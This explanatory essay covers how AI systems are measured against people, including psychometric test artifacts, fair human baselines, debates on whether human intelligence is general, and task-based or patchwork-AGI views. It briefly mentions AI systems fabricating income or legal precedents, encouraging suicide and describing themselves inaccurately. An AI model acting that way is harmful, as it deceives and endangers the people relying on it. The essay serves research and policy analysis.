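Real people's averages are also close to the middle of the scale. In one reference sample, they ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits. Sühr and colleagues point out that "human-like" averages in a model therefore show very little, because giving the same answer to every question would produce nearly the same result.

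Models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) subtracted each respondent's average score on reversed items from their average score on ordinary ones. The difference should be near zero, and it averaged near zero across about a million human responses. It was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For GPT-4 it was 0.6, which was still higher than for 89% of people.

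Those models are old, and there were only three of them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models and treated each as one respondent. They used the fact that a real trait pushes answers to opposite items in opposite directions, as with the three people in the table, while a bias toward one end of the scale pushes them in the same direction. Bias then accounts for a share of (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation between respondents' average answers to the two kinds of item before any answers are reversed.

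For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Bias therefore explained 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, it explained 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, were less biased than open ones, but all ten together are too few for firm conclusions.

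Psychologists usually check that the answers to a questionnaire's items agree with one another, but this check would not have revealed the problem. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on the usual index of consistency, which has a maximum of 1. On balanced questionnaires, the agreement between items fell to near zero, because the models' apparent consistency had come from the bias itself.

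Some researchers are more optimistic. A team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind developed what Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* calls the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots, and applied it to 18 models. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) shows that researchers can train models to answer more like people. On a questionnaire the models had not seen in training, their factor pattern had a similarity of about 0.80 to the human one, where 1 is a perfect match. But these models were built to simulate a range of human respondents, so their success shows that a language model can reproduce the human pattern but is no evidence that ordinary models have it.

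These results also don't transfer directly to tests of ability, since a model can't do well in mathematics by agreeing with everything. It is more relevant to check whether the same questions are hard for people and for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarizes work showing that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items, ten models made the questions look systematically easier than they were for people. This mismatch is milder than in the personality studies, but it suggests that each ability test needs its own check.

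### What makes a comparison unfair

A test can measure the right trait and still give a misleading result if the conditions favor one of the groups being compared. Psychologists who study infants and animals therefore distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, what an individual does on a particular occasion.

Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. Sometimes, however, removing such an obstacle makes little difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

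Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that when researchers compare machines with people, they should remove superficial obstacles and take seriously any difference that remains. They can do this by giving the machine human limits. For example, changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When one team put a model of the human retina in front of such classifiers, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the images briefly also mistook the cat for a dog.

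Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Some classifiers label a pattern of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle", which makes more sense given that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from similar lists, they agreed with the machine more often than they would have by chance.

In other cases, a fair test needs different materials for people and machines. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph, but they suddenly fail once the piece shrinks below a critical size. Machines seemed to decline gradually when researchers chose the pieces to suit people, but their performance also dropped suddenly when the pieces were chosen for machines.

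One difference remained after Firestone's checks. Image classifiers that process information in a single forward pass struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Even that conclusion may have been premature, because Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback within the network, contrary to earlier suggestions.

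Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it really has the competence, but when it fails, they seldom ask whether something else got in the way. Millière and Rathkopf call this failure to look for other causes "auxiliary oversight".

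A test can measure something different in a machine when people get more preparation for it. In a 2022 study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. Andrew Lampinen later gave models a few examples in the prompt, and they did as well as people or better.

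A model's score also depends on how the researcher gets the answer. A researcher can ask the model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often score higher on the probability check, because answering the question requires them to talk about grammar, which is a separate skill from following it.

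Time and tools raise similar problems. The same model can fail a math problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. Models also did badly at letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet, which critics took as a sign that they couldn't reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the puzzles required counting, which the models couldn't do reliably without running a program. More recently, Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that kept its reasoning between moves. People keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so in this respect that harness made the comparison fairer.

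Machines can also have unfair advantages. Some game-playing systems have had a constant view of the whole map and reactions no person could match, while people get tired, forget instructions and may be using a small screen. A machine can also benefit from practice if its training data included the test questions or very similar ones. Like a student who cheated, it may then score well without the competence the score suggests.

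A model's defenders could misuse this distinction to blame any failure on the format, the time limit or a missing tool. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by counting a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Counting may be separate from analogy, but planning ahead is hardly separate from the ability to organize a conference. Defenders should also have to show, as Lampinen did, that the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed.

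Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. Vannacci comes close to this assumption in holding that text prediction is enough to explain what models do. Millière and Rathkopf would ask how general the machine's method is. A model that has memorized a huge table of sums can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a model that has learned a general method for addition can, even if no person has ever used that method.

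They accept that research has to start from human abilities, because people provide the clearest examples of cognition. But they would use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, without requiring machines to have every human feature. This position is compatible with the argument that matching people is sufficient for general intelligence, but not with the claim that it is necessary.

### Who the people in a human baseline are

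Many published comparisons don't provide enough information to judge whether they were fair. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) examined claims that AI had surpassed people at language tasks and found that sources for the human scores left out basic facts, such as how many people took part or how the researchers recruited them. A claim about image classification relied on a single person's performance.

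Reporting of human baselines was still poor in early 2026. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only about a fifth disclosed how many people they tested. Just one report stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell whether they were.

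They then ran an experiment to measure how much such details matter. Volunteers answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks under four conditions. They got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterward, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those who read the question first and had unlimited time. A claim that a model has "superhuman" vision could therefore be true or false depending on the conditions under which people were tested, which almost no report mentions.

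Published baselines can also be hard to reproduce. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 98.95%. Participants in a newer study by Kang and colleagues scored at most 60.6%, although they only had to choose between two answers. The two studies used different sets of questions and answer formats, and some details may have been too small to see on the newer study's fixed-size display. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, since models also receive the question with the image, and letting them take their time. For tests that depend on fine detail, they also recommend letting people zoom in.

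*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. A critic who faults a model for an error should check how many people make the same error.

Some recent studies describe their participants much better, and these descriptions show how little the word "human" conveys on its own:

- *AwarenessBench* (2026) used 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. They could use calculators but not search engines or AI.
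- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 420 paid online workers, who were allowed to consult the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.
- *SciPredict* (2026) asked people to predict the results of scientific experiments. Of its participants, 74.4% had doctorates, and the researchers matched them to questions in their own fields.
- *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, recruited 24 experienced researchers. At least two attempted each task, and the better attempt became the baseline.

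Each choice can be reasonable, but the baselines mean different things. A model has to do better than a typical expert to beat the best of two or more experts. A model that beats online workers who have AI tools is partly beating other AI. A group of 12 is far too small to locate the 99th percentile.

Better reporting takes little effort compared with running the study. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers also have to report any important differences between the human test and the AI one. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why.

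### A score as a record of performance

A researcher can avoid much of this criticism by reporting only what a model did. If a model answers 90 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, that result holds whether or not the model has a trait called intelligence. Some achievements hardly need a test. The computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, is correct regardless of what its discovery shows about machine reasoning.

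Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks. They cite the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argues that competition on shared benchmarks has driven progress in machine learning. They also point to an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which model is better even if the exact percentages mean little.

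But rankings are this stable only when the models learned from the same data. People and language models didn't, so a model's lead over people on one test may disappear on another. Different models may not be comparable either. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer could raise a model's overall average by training it on law. Sühr and colleagues argue that it would be absurd to conclude that the model's general intelligence had increased.

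The narrower reading of scores answers the objection about traits, but it gives up much of what people want from a test. An employer, for example, cares about tasks that weren't on the test. Decades of research support using a human applicant's score to predict performance on other work, but for a model someone has to establish that link by testing it on the other work, or on a good sample of it. The narrower reading also does not answer the criticism of unfair conditions and poor baselines, because "better than people" is a claim about people even when it involves no trait.

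This affects the two human-based scores differently. Google DeepMind defines its faculties by what a system can accomplish, so a percentile from its protocol would validly show how a model compared with a sample of adults on certain tasks. The label "reasoning" would still suggest that the result extends to other reasoning tasks, which requires evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on the human theory for their percentages, because they use it to decide which abilities exist and how to group them.

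Sühr and colleagues would prefer new tests designed and calibrated for AI. They admit it isn't clear which population of models to calibrate them on. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, and developers release new models faster than psychologists usually validate a test. It took decades of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory in people.

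Early attempts to design measures for language models have had mixed results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a method that infers a model's values from its free-form writing instead of a questionnaire. The method largely reproduced the structure of an established theory of human values. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behavior, even with a questionnaire made for language models.

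## Whether human intelligence is general

The case for measuring machines against people depends on the premise that people have general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this premise. They think people are specialists who do well at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. If this view is right, a machine could match people in every faculty and still not be general.

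LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, has held this view for years. In an earlier talk, reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said he hated the term AGI because "Humans are highly specialized." He added that people can think only of the problems they are able to imagine.

### Chess, walking and the charge of circularity

Calling human intelligence general can mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, threading a needle and following an abstract argument. It can also mean that people can specialize in almost anything, such as surgery or plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because those who make them call the range of things people do "general" and then hold people up as the model of generality. The same method would show that bats are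 general if only the tasks bats can do were counted.

The charge is fair against anyone who cites human versatility as evidence that people are general, but it has less force against a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues can define "AGI" as a machine that matches a well-educated adult without making an empirical claim about adults.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. In a passage that Yampolskiy (2020) quotes in *Human ≠ AGI*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described human competence as a landscape and computers as water slowly rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are peaks. The skills at the peaks were important for survival over a very long time,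 which suggests that evolution made people good at them. A person's sense of what is difficult is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a task needs.

Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player of all time, yet he would lose to programs that aren't especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good only by human standards and that people in general are bad at chess. LeCun, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, says this is because brains are too slow and have too little memory to search the tree of possible moves.

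The chess example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how well people play, while generality concerns the range of tasks they can learn. Someone who learns chess but always plays badly has still learned it. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that they mean adapting to a task "at a high level", but then they need to specify how high. The standard can't be the best machine's level, because a very broad system might still lose to a program that only plays chess.

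Animals provide better examples, because they have some abilities that people can barely acquire. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation. The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an older essay that also denies that people have general-purpose minds, gives the example of squirrels, which can remember where they put several thousand acorns.

### Human-level AI is not the same as AGI

Yampolskiy distinguishes human-level AI from general AI, which many definitions blur together. He jokes about a company that invites the public to test its new AI. The system can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorize a phone number, and the company explains that this is human-level AI and most people can't do those things either. Nobody would build such a machine, but it fits a strict reading of "human-level."

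Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, people are not general if some agent can learn even one task that they can't. He suggests several such tasks that narrow AI systems had already done by 2020, including recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting a person's age, gender and smoking status from an image of the retina.

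It is hard to prove that nobody could ever learn to do these things, and few people have tried. Yampolskiy proposes estimating how fast an average person processes the relevant information. He would count a task as impossible for people if learning it would take longer than 120 years, a generous estimate of a human lifespan. He does not do this calculation for the examples on his list.

Chollet also cites more specific evidence from others. He points out that when people are asked to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than a very simple rule, which is to go to the farthest remaining point each time. People also can't handle spaces of four or more dimensions. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" and that generality comes in degrees.

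About a million nerve fibers carry signals from each eye to the brain, whose wiring is suited to images in which neighboring points belong together. LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently shuffles the fibers. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do. Although nobody has run this experiment, it illustrates how a brain can depend on assumptions about its input that the person never notices.

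These examples show that people have blind spots and that people can find them. Mathematicians work in four dimensions by using algebra, and researchers discovered what retinal images reveal by training a network on them. Whether such cases count as human abilities depends on whether people may use tools. Yampolskiy excludes computers, but a tester who allowed them would find that people can do a much wider range of tasks.

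### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, is the ability to do well across all computable environments. Hassabis's claim was about what a system could learn. According to The Decoder, he accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He based this on the Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that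 can carry out any computation. He regards human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

He also replied on chess that Carlsen doesn't play perfectly because his time and memory are limited. But he found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied that it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program if given enough memory. They added that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The Technium had similarly objected that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores their speed and storage capacity.

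This is a good answer to the argument from Turing machines. A person with a pencil and unlimited patience could work through any program by hand, but most programs would take longer than a lifetime. Running a program also differs from learning one from examples. Hassabis may well be right that a suitable teacher could explain any procedure to a system of this kind. If he meant that it could work out anything computable from data alone, the claim is too strong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe results on predicting endless sequences of zeros and ones. For every computable prediction method, there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other cases too, so no computable method can learn everything.

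The "tiny sliver" objection to the generality of human intelligence is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a task is to give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and so 2^1,048,576 possible tasks of this type, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Any physical system can master only a minute fraction of them, but nearly all of them are as patternless as a list of coin tosses, so failing to learn those is not a defect.

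Hassabis's point about invention also deserves more credit than Goldfeder and colleagues give it. They write that people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but no one's ancestors evolved to design airliners. If the range includes airliners because designing them draws on planning and spatial reasoning, it may include anything people ever manage to do, and then no human achievement could disprove the claim. But a 747 is the work of thousands of people with drawings, computers and a written record of earlier failures, so it is stronger evidence of what humanity can do with tools than of what a single brain can do.

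Much of this dispute is about words. LeCun and Hassabis agree that people play chess worse than machines, that finite systems specialize, and that people can nevertheless learn an impressive variety of things. They disagree about whether to call that variety "general". Hassabis's strongest claim is that people can learn everything computable, but he doesn't need it. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him elsewhere as defining AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and a machine could meet that definition whether or not the claim is true.

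Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about semantics. They reply that words matter when they define a whole field's goal, and that the belief that human intelligence is general has led researchers to try to imitate people. This is a reason to choose the words carefully, but it does not show that Hassabis is wrong about the brain.

The remaining factual questions are about degree. One is how many of the tasks that matter an average person could learn in a year, and how well. The other is how much worse people get when a task departs from the conditions their brains are suited to, as with the longest route. Researchers could test both, though they would first have to agree on which tasks matter.

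### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that true generality is impossible. David Wolpert and others published the first versions of the theorem in the 1990s. In the version about learning from examples, all prediction methods do equally well on unseen cases, on average over all possible problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tried six kinds, all of them bad, and wants to predict whether each of the other two will be tasty. There are four possible outcomes and four possible predictions. The table shows how many of the two kinds each prediction gets right under each outcome.

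| Truth about the two untried bowls | Predict both tasty | Predict only the first tasty | Predict only the second tasty | Predict neither tasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first tasty | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second tasty | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither tasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average, all four equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, if "neither" has a 70% chance and the others 10% each | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

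With equal weights, every prediction is right half the time on average, whatever method produced it and even though the first six bowls were all bad. But the result depends on the weights. If six bad bowls make it likely that the others are bad too, as in the last row, predicting "neither" is right 80% of the time and predicting "both" only 20%.

Treating all possibilities as equally likely is a strange assumption. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the assumption amounts to supposing that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all methods then perform equally well.

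Wolpert doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he describes the equal weighting as a tool for proving other results. He writes that a method's practical value depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. He also warns that knowing real problems are not all equally likely isn't enough to choose a method. Some unequal weightings would favor a method based on the assumption that past results will reverse.

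*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides the evidence on how real problems are distributed. The paper measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. A very short program can produce a million ones in a row, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin tosses. The chance that a random string can be compressed by 21 bits or more is below one in a million. Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal, which means they contain patterns.

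Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a learner built for one domain could exploit the patterns in another. They trained networks designed for images on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, treating each entry as a pixel. The networks generalized well even though the tables had no spatial structure. The researchers also found that GPT-3, and even untrained language models with random weights, favored simple sequences over complex ones. They conclude that real problems share enough structure for one learner to handle many of them. Their tests don't show that such a learner would match the best specialist on each problem.

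This undermines the way Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem. An AGI has to work in only one universe, and the problems in this universe are far from random. They also argue that a fixed budget of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This assumes that effort on one task doesn't help with another, and they concede that it sometimes does. The theorem doesn't show how much a specialized system gains over a general one on useful work, which is an engineering question.

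A weaker result holds without any assumption about how likely each problem is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say, roughly, that for any method that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. If human learning works like a fixed rule from data to conclusions, then people must logically have such blind spots, as must every machine. Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn whatever any other agent can. AGI so defined would be impossible unless the definition counted only problems that arise in our universe.

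Wolpert's analysis shows that an AI can't escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, although Yampolskiy thinks it could. A scientist might test several methods on data held back from training and use the one that does best. This procedure is itself a method for turning data into predictions, so the theorem applies to it too. Over all possible problems, it does no better than picking the method that did worst. But Goldblum and colleagues found that picking the best one works well on real data, so Yampolskiy may be right about what a practical system could achieve.

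### Human level as a landmark

If human intelligence is broad but specialized, a threshold at human level can mislead, for example by being too low for tasks people do badly. Matching people at guessing age from a retinal image would be no achievement, and a machine that multiplied only as well as people would be worse than a pocket calculator.

The human standard can also be too high. People are extremely good at hand-eye coordination, so a definition that includes physical skill sets a hard standard even for a machine intended for drug design. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI can be groundbreaking without being general, just as a person can.

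The threshold may also cover the wrong tasks, because a list of human abilities leaves out useful tasks that no person can do. Testers can often score such tasks without a human baseline. For instance, they can check a system that estimates age from the retina against the patients' dates of birth.

Human performance is still a useful comparison. Even Goldfeder and colleagues, who would rather measure how quickly a system adapts, allow that it can be "a useful reference point" early in development. It remains useful later because people currently do most of the work that AI might take over. An employer deciding whether to use a system needs to know whether it does the job better than the staff, even if both are far from the best performance possible.

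Engineers still rate engines in horsepower, though engines are now much stronger than horses. Using the unit does not imply that a horse is the ideal engine. It works because a horse and an engine can lift the same load, and an engineer can time both. People and machines are easier to compare in this way on a finished piece of work than on a faculty like reasoning.

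## The case for judging machines by the tasks they can do

Most people who make decisions about an AI system have a particular task in mind. An employer might want to know whether it can process invoices, and a medical regulator whether it can spot tumors on a scan. Supporters of task accumulation think these are the questions worth asking, and they see no need to announce that a system has become generally intelligent.

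Judging machines by the tasks they can do avoids much of the trouble with using tests designed for people, because a varied sample of invoices shows fairly directly how well a system processes invoices, and a bookkeeper can check the answers.

Supporters can argue that we lose nothing by dropping the question of whether a system is AGI. Suppose a company has listed the 500 tasks its staff do, and knows how often a system succeeds at each one, how much its mistakes cost and how much it costs to use. Declaring the system AGI would not change any decision about those tasks. It could matter only as a prediction about tasks the company hasn't tested. Much of the dispute over task accumulation is about how useful that prediction is.

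A researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, took this approach, trying AI on tasks from their own job. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page that accompanies an academic paper. The researcher gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the paper and the original page, described the graphs the replica should contain, and supplied a range for each parameter. To succeed, Claude Code had to produce a working replica as good as the published version. The result is a poor guide to other people's jobs, but there is probably no better way to find out how well AI can do the researcher's own.

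### Useful or dangerous without matching people

The essay *Humanitas ex machina* accepts that human performance is the natural starting point for someone thinking of replacing an accountant with an AI. But an AI that is 80% as good and 99% cheaper could still be worth using, depending on what is in the missing 20%. A client might not mind if the AI is bad at gently pointing out that they spend too much, but would mind if it made up income to cover the overspending.

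The overall percentage isn't enough for the client to decide whether to switch. In a hypothetical case, the accountant charges $2,000 a year and the AI $20, so switching saves $1,980. If reporting made-up income would cost the client $50,000, the expected saving disappears once the AI is about four percentage points more likely than the accountant to make that mistake in a given year. Another AI might also be 80% as good overall but never make up income. The client therefore needs results for separate tasks, including the cost of the worst errors.

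Human level is an equally poor guide to danger. *Humanitas ex machina* points out that AI systems have run people over, given bad legal advice and encouraged suicide while still inferior to people in various ways. A regulator who waited for human-level AI before acting would have missed all of these harms. Conversely, the companies trying to build AI smarter than people assume they can make it safe. If they are right, a system can exceed human level without being dangerous. The essay calls AGI measured against people a "vanity metric".

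Testing machines on every task, from changing a diaper to building a financial model, would be an enormous undertaking. A 2022 paper on how AI might affect occupations proposed 328 benchmarks. An employer can avoid this problem by testing only the tasks it pays for, but a regulator can't, because the harmful use may be one that no customer asked about.

The standard of quality matters as much as the task. Mertens and Thompson, researchers at MIT, estimated how often AI models complete text-based work that takes people three to four hours. At a minimally sufficient standard, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. For work graded "superior", the rate never exceeded 50%, however much time the model had, according to Fortune (2026). A manager who needs rough drafts and one who needs finished contracts could therefore draw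 opposite conclusions from the same study.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a leading early AI researcher, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. In a passage that Foresight Institute quotes, he requires AI programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. This score could rise for decades without anyone having to decide when AI became general. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, receptionist, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The physical jobs make this test broader than the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out physical skill.

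Nilsson later changed the question to whether machines *could* do the jobs, whether or not employers had automated them. Part of his reason, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. The change also keeps laws and customers' preferences from affecting the score, since either can stop an employer from using a machine that can do the work.

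MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, suggests making the test more precise with a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each. But an exam that works for human lawyers may not catch a machine that invents precedents, so a trial period on real cases would be better evidence.

Nilsson only partly supported task accumulation. In the 2005 article he argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. Yet a thousand separate programs and one teachable machine would get the same score on his test if they covered the same jobs. The difference would appear only when an employer created a new job, which the teachable machine could learn but the collection could do only if someone wrote another program.

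### General ability as a growing set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, argues that a collection of specialized systems could also extend itself. He defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a document, steering a car and designing an aircraft are all services. Large services use smaller ones, much as a firm employs specialists. Drexler expects AI services to spread until they cover nearly every task, and calls the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

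Much of the argument depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. The two usually go together in people, but an AI system can have either without the other. Drexler imagines a drug that stops a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, and says we would still recognize the scientist's intelligence.

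By this reasoning, GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories matters less than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as long as its developers do the learning for it. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, can collect data from millions of miles of driving, train a better system, and send it to every car, so no car has to learn by itself. The method is less helpful for remembering what a single user said yesterday, because a developer is unlikely to build that into the next version.

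Drexler holds that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), this ability is itself a service. The AI systems providing it would respond to a request by suggesting ways to meet it, asking for clarification, building and testing a new system, and improving that system after feedback. Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the slides for a talk that January.

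CAIS is therefore more than a count of tasks, because even a million services would cover only a fixed set of tasks without the one that develops new services. To find out whether a collection was general in Drexler's sense, a tester would have to ask for something new, then measure how long it took to arrive and how much help people had to give. Chollet wants to know something similar about a single system, whereas Drexler allows one system to do the learning and another to do the work.

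Drexler's account of how developers would build these services has proved less accurate. He thought that services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design would, or easily could, come from largely separate systems. Today a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. But a developer can still turn that model into a narrower service by training it further on one field or restricting its instructions and tools. The services view remains a good description of what customers buy, even when many of the products use the same model.

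### Groups of specialized agents

AGI might also arrive as a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Agents are AI systems that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this idea the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis and cite Drexler's model as a precedent.

Their example is a report on a company's finances. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income from the filings, and a third to run code that analyzes the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a summary, so the group can do a financial analysis that none of its members can do alone.

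The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, think economics favors this arrangement. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. Shared standards for how agents communicate make it easier to find the right agent and pass it a task. But if connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to emerge.

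Patchwork AGI would complicate the plan of testing systems one at a time. Testing the four agents separately would not show what they can do together, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Tomašev and colleagues add that general ability could appear suddenly if someone introduced a better program for dividing up the work, and that people might not notice at once. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

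Tomašev and colleagues combine task accumulation with a threshold. They would count a network as AGI if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough fields to qualify as general intelligence. Someone would still have to decide how many fields are enough. In a weaker sense, they also accept a network in which people do narrow jobs such as physical work, as long as the AI agents set the objectives and coordinate. Counting the tasks that network finished would partly measure what people can do.

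### Specific goals in place of AGI

The same preference for particular tasks can guide research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want researchers to state highly specific scientific, engineering and social goals, and to pursue many of them by different methods. They argue that the term AGI makes people think they agree on a goal when they don't.

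Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the phrase "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone important decisions. A developer who promises a general assistant can put off deciding who it is for, what counts as good work and which failures are unacceptable. Making those decisions later will take more work, just as programmers later have to fix the shortcuts in their code. The word "general" is also ambiguous. They list eight meanings it has had in machine learning, including coping with many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and having a variety of goals. They also relay an engineering objection that a product is hard to test under its normal operating conditions if the developer advertises it for every condition.

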